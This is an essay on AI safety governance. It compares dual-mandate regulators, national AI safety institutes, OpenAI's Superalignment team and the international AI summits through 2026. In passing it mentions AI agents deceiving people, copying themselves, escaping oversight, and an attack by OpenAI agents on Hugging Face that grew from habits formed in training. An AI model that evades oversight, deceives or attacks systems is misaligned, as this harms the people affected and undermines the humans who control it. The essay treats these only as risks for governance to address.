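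The dual mandate did its most visible damage in offshore drilling. The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars from them and regulated the safety of their rigs. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and starting an enormous oil spill. The national commission on the disaster concluded that the pursuit of revenue had weakened oversight. The agency's budget had reached its lowest point in 1996, just as companies were moving into deep water. Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict this neglect of oversight, because revenue is easier to measure than safety.

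Within a month of the explosion, the interior secretary ordered the agency split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. The commission went further and recommended that the head of the safety body serve a fixed term, so that policy wouldn't change with the president. Congress didn't enact this. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. In 2019 the bureau relaxed some of the well rules it had written after the disaster.

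The three cases are decent evidence that a dual mandate does harm, but weak evidence that removing it helps. The aviation and drilling reforms followed disasters, which would have made companies and regulators more careful for a while whatever Congress did.

The cases also concern only one kind of separation, between promoting an activity and policing it. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended taking responsibility for offshore safety away from Britain's energy department. That responsibility went to the Health and Safety Executive, which also covers factories and building sites. The reform separated safety from promotion and merged it with other safety work. A government could do the same with AI by putting tests for bioweapons risks and bias in one agency, provided that a different agency promoted the use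 of AI.

### Authority and knowledge in the Columbia inquiry

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had punched a hole in its left wing 82 seconds after launch. During the flight, engineers asked several times for pictures that might have shown the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests. Foam had struck shuttles many times before without causing a disaster, so managers treated such strikes as a maintenance problem.

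NASA's safety staff sat in the meetings where managers discussed the foam strike on Columbia. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that they had been passive and had not given worried engineers a way to be heard. The Board attributed this partly to funding, since the shuttle programme paid for most of the safety work it received. The safety staff also couldn't do detailed analysis of their own, and to object, they had to argue in a committee against people who nearly always knew more.

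Supporters of separation can point to the board's first organisational recommendation, an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every request to waive one. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. One of the board's models was the US Navy's submarine safety programme, in which a project manager needs the agreement of engineers outside the project to set aside a safety requirement.

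Supporters of joint work can cite the same pages. NASA already had a safety office with its own name and staff, and it made no difference to the decision that mattered. The board also asked NASA to reorganise the office that was supposed to integrate the shuttle's parts, because nobody had a complete view of how the parts affected one another. Foam from the fuel tank, which one team managed, had hit the wing, which another team managed. The board therefore wanted the people who could refuse a waiver to be independent, and the people who understood the shuttle to be in closer contact.

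The shuttle flew 22 more times after the accident without losing a crew, but that is weaker evidence of improved safety than it seems. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about two in three.

### What the AI safety bodies do

The founding document of Britain's AI Safety Institute said it would test for privacy harms, biased outputs and discrimination as well as loss of control and dangerous capabilities. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. In *AI Security Institute*, the science secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had. He said the institute's work didn't centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which his department handled elsewhere. The institute would concentrate on serious risks such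 as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would have a new team on criminal misuse.

Kyle's "always" is hard to reconcile with the founding document. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) says the mandate is broader than before because it now includes threats such as AI-enabled cyber-attacks. Both descriptions are partly right, since the institute gained work on crime and security while its social remit shrank. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected that the institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory pointed towards military use of these models, which has its own dangers. Armed forces that want to use AI may be less willing to hear bad news about it, but a partnership alone doesn't show that anyone has softened a result.

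The institute now tests the most powerful models before release, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's website, its researchers found that two recent open models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. They have also published a large study of how AI persuades people, so the narrower remit hasn't limited them to weapons and hacking.

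The institute is specialised but not independent. Its website describes it as a directorate of the science department, and Kyle renamed it just after his department launched a plan to make Britain a leading centre of AI. It also can't compel anyone to give it access to a model. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, its access rests on voluntary agreements, and in September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. By 12 October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

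The American institute has changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a small dual mandate: to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. In autumn 2026, after President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

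Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* said in November 2026 that the center, CAISSI, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said a White House office had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

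Some work continues. In October, Scale AI released a test, developed with the centre, of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models often recognised a question as risky and answered it anyway.

Some people told the Associated Press that moving testers closer to the president could give their findings more weight. It also puts them near people whose main job is promoting AI. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, its task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World". No one has shown that the White House changed or suppressed a test result, but outsiders would struggle to find such a case while CAISSI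 publishes nothing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government also hadn't released its framework for testing advanced models.

China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which eight universities, laboratories and think tanks launched in Paris in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Its name puts safety and development together, as Chinese leaders usually do. A few weeks before the launch, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared the two to the brakes and accelerator of a car. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that the association mainly represents China in talks abroad and advises the government. It doesn't test models itself, though several of its members do.

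Singer and colleagues suggest that one member, an industrial research centre under the industry ministry with little background in AI, may be there to represent development. They also found that the association concentrates on catastrophic risks more than many of the newer institutes elsewhere do. A body with "development" in its name can evidently still work from a narrow idea of safety. But the association has no power over Chinese developers, so its example can't show whether a merged body would police them well. The study dates from June 2025, and the association may have taken on more since.

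### The Superalignment team

AI companies also have to choose whether to give safety its own team. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much cleverer than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

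Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing resources. *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI never delivered the share of computing power it had promised the team. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its other research groups to integrate the work more deeply. Leike went to Anthropic to lead a team working on much the same problem.

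OpenAI's explanation, which may have been sincere, is the standard case for merging: researchers who sit with the people training a model will hear about problems sooner. But by Leike's account, the team struggled because it depended for computing power on managers who also had products to launch. Spreading its members around the company doesn't remove that conflict and makes it harder to see, because there is no longer a safety budget to compare with the promise. Leike is hardly a neutral witness, though, since he led the team and was leaving, and OpenAI has never published figures showing how much computing power the team got.

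Later in 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board the authority to delay a release over safety concerns. This committee is closer to what the Columbia board wanted than the Superalignment team was, because the team had researchers and a budget, at least on paper, but no announced power to stop anything.

### Narrower talks and narrower rules

There is also a case for separation even without conflicts of interest, because people get more done when they focus on one subject at a time.

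Hung (2025) argues in *Breaking Down AI Safety* that as international AI summits took in more subjects, participants confused different risks and engaged with each less deeply. He expects agreement to come more easily on small, specific problems, and suggests that governments could build a wider framework from those agreements. He would keep the broad meetings, because they include people whom specialists would leave out, and run focused groups alongside them.

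Hung gives no example of a narrow negotiation that succeeded where a broad one had failed, but arms control has a good one. From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests, but they couldn't agree on how to inspect for underground explosions. In July 1963 they left out underground tests and agreed to ban the rest in under two weeks. All three went on testing underground for decades. Governments didn't adopt a treaty banning every kind of test until 1996, and it has never come into force. A narrow agreement on AI might likewise come quickly and leave the hardest problem unsolved. It would still be worth having if the danger it addressed was serious enough, as fallout from atmospheric tests was.

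Dean Ball, who later worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes a similar argument about domestic rules. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he doubts that a regime for all AI is currently possible, because the technology has too many uses and the ability to build it spreads quickly to small developers whom the state can hardly track. A regime for frontier AI is more achievable because only a few firms build the most advanced systems. Those firms also show what many others will be able to do a year or so later, so watching them gives governments some warning.

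Ball would attach the rules to the company rather than to a particular model. A legal threshold based on computing power goes out of date as models change, while the company remains. Rules on the company could also cover models it uses only internally, such as the prototype behind most of OpenAI's July 2026 attack. He lists several jobs that only the developer can lead, such as checking training data for security problems and making the model resist manipulation.

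This is a persuasive case for starting with frontier developers but a weaker one for stopping there, and Ball expects that a different regime may be necessary once advanced AI is established. It also does not support a separate government safety agency. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and he instead proposes several competing private bodies that the government would license and supervise. Developers that chose to join would not be held liable for harm when customers misused their models. Since developers would choose which body certified them, the bodies would have a reason to be lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the conflict of interest resembles the one that a dual mandate creates inside an agency.

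### Independent authority with shared information

The arguments against dual mandates are about who should make the decision and who should pay the people making it, and none of them is a reason to keep those people uninformed.

American aviation shows that a safety body can have independent authority and still share information. A 1974 law took the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, out of the transport department because investigators might have to criticise the department. The board can't make rules, but it publishes its findings, and the transport secretary must reply in writing to its recommendations within 90 days. Its investigators work closely with the FAA, the airline and the manufacturer at the scene of a crash, then reach their own conclusions about the cause.

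Keeping safety separate can make people more willing to report problems. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses. It soon concluded that they would be more open with an agency that couldn't take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports and removing the names. Engineers at an AI company might likewise be reluctant to tell a regulator that an agent had nearly escaped from a test.

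Britain is trying a version of this for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and a government department will jointly plan how to contain AI agents that get out of control. Some people also work on both sides. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. An adviser with two posts can pass warnings quickly between them, but she may also feel pressure to align the institute's advice with the Taskforce's plans.

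Britain has done more to connect its government AI safety institute with ministries than to give it authority over developers. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed out that the October plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. Even the proposed duty to report incidents might apply only to the victims, such as operators of essential services. The government's institute can share its findings with every ministry, but a developer can still release a model despite them.

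## Forums that put safety, development and use on one agenda

Most governments have no frontier developer at home, so they can influence frontier developers only through agreements with other governments or with the companies. Governments have met at four international AI summits since 2023, and each summit has covered more subjects than the last. The summits are therefore the best available test of whether a wider agenda leads to decisions that were not made at narrower meetings, or to fewer and vaguer safety commitments.

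### Bletchley and Seoul

The summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had the narrowest subject. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Its stated agenda is the risk from frontier AI, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The governments promised only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support a network of researchers and meet again in 2024.

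Even at Bletchley, governments discussed more than safety. They began by affirming that people should design, develop, deploy and use AI safely, and they mentioned its use in housing, schools and courts. They also welcomed policies that would help developing countries build AI capacity.

The most practical agreement at Bletchley came from a smaller group that didn't include China. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the EU met separately with the main AI companies about testing new models.

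At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the hosts widened the agenda to cover safety, innovation and "inclusivity", which meant sharing the benefits of AI. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the three texts that governments agreed there. In the longest, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or if it escaped human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to define the thresholds at which such risks would become severe and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris.

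Sixteen companies also made promises at Seoul. According to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, each company promised that by the Paris summit it would publish a safety framework setting out when a risk was intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below that threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. The sixteen included the Chinese company Zhipu, although the Chinese government signed none of the Seoul texts.

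The most specific safety commitments of the summit series came from Seoul, which had already added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. Safety had its own section there, with a deadline and a list of companies that had to meet it, and the two added subjects don't seem to have weakened it.

A large weakness of the company promises was that each company would choose its own thresholds. The companies also promised to assess risks before and during training, but only "as appropriate", which let them decide when an assessment was necessary. OpenAI was one of the sixteen companies, and the habits behind its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 developed during training, a stage the promises covered.

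### Paris and New Delhi

In February 2025, the Paris summit replaced "safety" in its title with "action". Business Standard reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and that the United States and Britain refused. The signatories praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added no comparably detailed safety commitments and adopted no thresholds for severe risk.

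The United States and Britain refused for different reasons. The US government thought there was too much talk of safety and regulation, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The British government wanted more on one part of safety, national security, and also complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance.

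A year later, India held the AI Impact Summit, which Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes as the first of the series in the Global South. The list of endorsements in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. (Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91 countries and organisations, so a few may have joined later.)

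| Summit | Main subject | Governments that signed | Specific safety commitments | Access and development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Risks from frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Support for shared research, another summit | One paragraph on help with capacity |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 and the EU (ministers), without China | Proposals on severe-risk thresholds, and 16 companies to publish safety frameworks | General support for training, joint research and wider access to resources |
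| Paris, 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, without the US and Britain | No comparable new ones | Reducing digital divides, a platform for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Spreading the benefits of AI | 87 countries and the EU, including the US, Britain and China | None; a voluntary collection of tools for "trusted" AI | A voluntary charter on access and several voluntary platforms |

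The words "safe" and "safety" occur fifteen times in the Bletchley Declaration but never in the New Delhi Declaration. The latter's section on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures and policies that "enable innovation", but doesn't mention weapons, deception or loss of control. Iran and Israel both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did Russia and Ukraine, which suggests that it required little of anyone.

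The Declaration itself gave developing countries very little in return for the missing safety commitments. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, and governments mostly "take note" of the initiatives they list. The main promise on access, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, is described as voluntary and non-binding. The Declaration contains no promise of a specific sum of money or amount of computing power, and the "$200 billion boost" in Nolan's headline was not part of it. Because the agenda had become vaguer on access too, it is hard to argue that access had displaced safety.

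The companies at New Delhi promised something that was missing at Bletchley. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) reports that, according to India's IT minister, frontier companies agreed to study how people use AI in practice and to support testing in more languages and settings. A model that recognises a dangerous request in English may miss it in Telugu, and a meeting about use is a natural place to notice that. But ministers at Seoul had already recognised that tests should take account of different languages and cultures, so the New Delhi promise supports a wider agenda only modestly. The companies also agreed to gather evidence, not to withhold a model that did badly in Telugu.

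### The UN Dialogue in Geneva

The United Nations held an even wider forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its four themes were the opportunities and effects of AI; the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights and human oversight. According to the United Nations, the theme on safe AI also covered how compatible different countries' rules are. The Dialogue's remit excluded military uses.

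Reports of the attendance differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the German political foundation FES, reports around 4,000 participants. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports over 12,000, but that figure covers the whole week, which included two other large events.

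The best figures to use are 3,000 participants and 163 delegations. They were published with the co-chairs' summary, and they separate national delegations from the thousand or so other organisations that attended. The higher numbers may include people who registered but did not attend, or who went only to side events, but none of the reports includes a counting method. Thirty of the UN's 193 members apparently sent no delegation, although the meeting was open to all of them.

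Before the meeting, the organisers spent six months collecting views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, reports that governments were the only group to put building capacity first. Most other groups, which included companies, academics and campaigners, put safety first. A wide forum doesn't remove that disagreement, and its chairs have to decide how to report it.

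The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop and govern AI, so they need investment and cooperation.
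- Governments and developers must consider human rights at every stage of a system's life, and protecting children in particular.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

AI safety was one of the four themes, but none of the four points mentions it by name. Protecting children from harm is safety in the broad sense, and it had support elsewhere that summer too. At their summit in Évian in June, the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies called for joint action against AI-generated abuse images and for chatbots that adapt their language for children. The four points don't cover safety in the narrow sense. People can agree that chatbots shouldn't harm children without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

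The four points, however, poorly reflect what people heard in Geneva. The UN's new scientific panel presented its first report there. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also co-chairs the panel. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents could do was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reports that Secretary-General António Guterres named safety and red lines among his four priorities, along with capacity and transparency. Several participants in a Brookings discussion later that month thought the panel's report had extended the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the Geneva talks abstract.

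The Dialogue was probably the first time that governments that had never attended an AI safety summit heard that evidence from a body they had helped to create, though they may not have acted on it. An event report by the Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in technology, records a view among participants in Geneva that UN meetings on AI had created places to exchange ideas but were not open about how contributions affected the outcome. The panel makes no policy recommendations because its co-chairs think these would politicise its evidence. The Dialogue is authorised to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

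### China's formula

China's standing position on whether safety or development should come first is "coordinating development and security", a phrase its leaders used for the economy as a whole before they applied it to AI. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so the phrase can cover a laboratory accident, a cyber-attack or a threat to the state.

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It calls on governments to give equal weight to development and security, to test systems according to their risk and to keep AI under human control. It also states that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. At a conference in Shanghai in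 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it.

On a sympathetic reading, the formula describes the position of most countries better than the Bletchley agenda did. A government that has no advanced AI cannot make it safe, and one that depends on a foreign supplier can suddenly lose access. Chinese officials present the new organisation as a way to help members build their own abilities. This has some basis, because Chinese companies have released models openly. The formula also hasn't stopped people in China from addressing safety. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that Chinese law uses the same categories of risk as the *International AI Safety Report*, and China's AI Safety and Development Association concentrates on catastrophic risks despite its name.

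*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees governance through the UN as a way to weaken American leadership and win goodwill while the United States withdraws. When China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke to the Security Council in September 2025, he attacked "high fences around a small yard", meaning American controls on chip exports. If every country has a right to develop AI, those controls violate that right. The word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, is also useful to China, since its rules on chatbots treat political content as a matter of security.

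The two readings are compatible, because a government can want influence and also provide models that a hospital in Jakarta finds useful. The United States has similarly mixed motives, since it wants other countries to adopt American AI along with American standards. In June 2026 it persuaded 34 other nations to sign a statement on AI opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, its group for securing the supply of chips and minerals. Some participants in the Brookings discussion feared that the rival groups would deepen the world's division into two camps.

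The record of the World AI Cooperation Organization is too short to favour either reading. According to Tanner and colleagues, speakers at the discussion described the launch as more about appearances than clear commitments, with no Western members and few African ones. Better evidence would come from a conflict between development and safety, such as whether the organisation would ask a Chinese laboratory to delay releasing a model that was both useful to poor countries and dangerous. "Coordinating" the two aims doesn't determine which should take priority in such a case.

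### The argument from countries that import AI

Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America have less to gain from rivalry between the great powers, so they make a stronger case for a joint agenda than those powers do. They argue that a country that buys nearly all its AI from abroad cannot treat access, capacity and safety as separate priorities.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) gives the most concrete version. It treats AI safety as a sociotechnical matter that covers significant threats to people and the environment, which is close to the broad sense of the term. Its African examples include an attempt to use ChatGPT to influence Ghana's presidential election, call-centre jobs in Kenya that automation could remove, and old computer hardware dumped near Accra.

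They connect capacity to safety mainly through computing power. Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers, and testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, so African researchers struggle to check the models that Africans use. A survey of responsible AI found evidence of work on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. It looked for government rules, government action and work by other groups, and found evidence of all three only in Kenya.

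Suppose a clinic in northern Ghana wants to use an AI triage assistant. Most of the clinic's patients speak Dagbani, but the developer tested the model in English. Before the clinic can trust the assistant, somebody has to collect descriptions of symptoms in Dagbani, have doctors judge them and run the model on them. This work both builds capacity and tests safety, so a budget officer could file it under either. If the clinic has one doctor for 20,000 people, denying patients access to the assistant until the tests are perfect will also cost lives.

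Segun and colleagues propose five things:

- policy that puts first the human rights of the people most exposed to economic and social harm from AI;
- an African AI Safety Institute;
- public education about AI;
- an early-warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages;
- a yearly forum on AI safety and security at the African Union.

Two of the five are specialised safety bodies. The group says the idea of AI safety can't be separated from its wider context, but it still wants an institute and a forum of its own for safety. These positions are compatible because whether safety belongs on a wider agenda is a separate question from whether it needs its own institutions. The group's position suggests that people without a safety institute value one more than some who have already renamed theirs.

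Governments ranked these aims when the UN asked, and put capacity first, so the claim that the aims can't be ranked goes too far. Some may have put capacity first because they see it as a condition of safety, but a finance ministry can't easily avoid choosing between the two. If Ghana can afford twenty AI specialists, those who are teaching nurses to use the assistant aren't testing it. The argument against ranking works for resources that serve both aims, such as computing power and language data. It is less useful for deciding how specialists should spend their time, or whether to buy a cheap, untested model.

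It also leaves out hazards that more local capacity would not reduce. A clinic in Ghana would be as exposed to an engineered virus as one in London, and neither Ghana nor Britain can do much about it without the cooperation of the governments and companies that control frontier models. Importing countries therefore have a strong interest in narrow-sense safety, and a forum that spends all its time on access may serve them badly.

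### The narrower bargains of autumn 2026

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much smaller groups took up exactly those hazards.

In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to do the same, and Elon Musk posted his support. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

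Only the part about evaluators immediately became a commitment, perhaps because a company can let evaluators in without waiting for a rival to do the same. But a company that slows down while its rivals advance may lose the race, as a state may in the model by Stafford and colleagues. The proposal also covers only development. If the companies did slow down, a hospital in Nairobi would wait longer for a better model without having had any say.

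The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi. If something like the July attack hit a company in Shanghai, American officials could use the channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered it. The two governments also agreed to a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Axios reported that the Americans called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", so even the narrower of the year's agreements had to let each side describe it differently.

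The channel has only two members and one purpose, but it came out of a summit that also dealt with tariffs and other trade issues. Leaders can discuss many subjects and still reach a specific agreement on one of them, provided that somebody has prepared it. In the July discussion at Brookings, participants had doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the United States and China first cooperated on particular issues, such as responding to incidents with openly released models. The channel is at least a start on such cooperation.

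On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a dedicated board committee. Five of the six had made the original Seoul commitments. An external auditor could fix a weakness in those commitments, which mostly left the companies to judge their own compliance.

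The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. If he chooses his new Super Intelligence Force, the overseer will be a body created to keep America ahead. The accord also has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to abandon a model whose risks a company can't control. A short agenda and few signatories evidently don't guarantee a strong agreement.

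### Dilution and support

The agenda widened from Bletchley to Seoul, yet the commitments became more specific. Only after Seoul do the texts fit the simplest account of the four summits, that safety received less attention as the agenda grew. The Paris statement did not follow up the ministers' plan for severe-risk thresholds, and by New Delhi even the vocabulary had disappeared.

The number of signatories may affect how general a summit's commitments are more than the number of subjects does. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul, and sixteen companies made the firmest promises. Any text that 87 countries endorse must be acceptable to the least willing of them. Bletchley had one main subject and 28 countries, but its declaration was also mostly general, and a smaller group took on the practical work on testing. After Seoul, the number of signatories and the number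 of subjects changed at the same time, so four summits aren't enough to separate their effects.

A change of government in Washington further complicates the comparison. In 2023 and 2024 the United States helped to write the safety commitments. By September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was telling the Security Council that existential risk was an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS. The Indian hosts got an American signature that the French hosts had failed to get, and leaving out safety may have helped. The published texts don't show whether it did, so somebody would have to compare the drafts and find out who removed what.

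A year after Kratsios's speech, the same administration signed an accord on controlling advanced AI and agreed to an incident channel with China. The more likely causes are that American officials were worried about more capable models and had a real attack to explain, since no forum had narrowed its agenda. How broad an agenda is may matter less than whether powerful governments are worried when they meet.

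The wide forums brought in more countries, but it is less clear that they won safety more supporters. The embassy's list for New Delhi includes 26 of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley and 61 others, and the number of African countries rose from three to twelve. However, the declaration those governments endorsed doesn't mention safety, so their signatures are no evidence that they support it. There is a stronger case that the UN Dialogue won supporters, because it put a scientific report with serious warnings in front of 163 delegations. The Dialogue produced agreement on protecting children and human rights, but the co-chairs recorded none on catastrophic risk.

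The wide forums gathered support for safety in the broad sense but let safety in the narrow sense fade from their conclusions. People who think AI's worst dangers are speculative will consider this an improvement, but it is a loss for anyone who takes those dangers seriously. The private deals of autumn 2026 made up for only part of that loss, because they are not binding and leave out nearly every country that would share the consequences.

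Summit declarations are also a limited guide to what governments and companies do. Several large developers published their safety frameworks close to the Seoul deadline, but some had written theirs earlier and might have published them anyway. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at Bletchley, and its second edition came out in the month of the New Delhi summit. Government institutes kept testing models while diplomats stopped mentioning the institutes. Safety may have dropped out of the declarations partly because specialists had taken over the work.

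At Seoul, ministers set themselves a deadline for agreeing on thresholds, but no later summit was assigned to check whether they had met it. The Paris and New Delhi summits could have kept every session on jobs, languages and access and still spent an hour on the missing thresholds. A wide agenda makes it easier for such an item to disappear without anyone opposing it, so a host who wants to keep it needs to name someone responsible for it and include it in the next summit's text.
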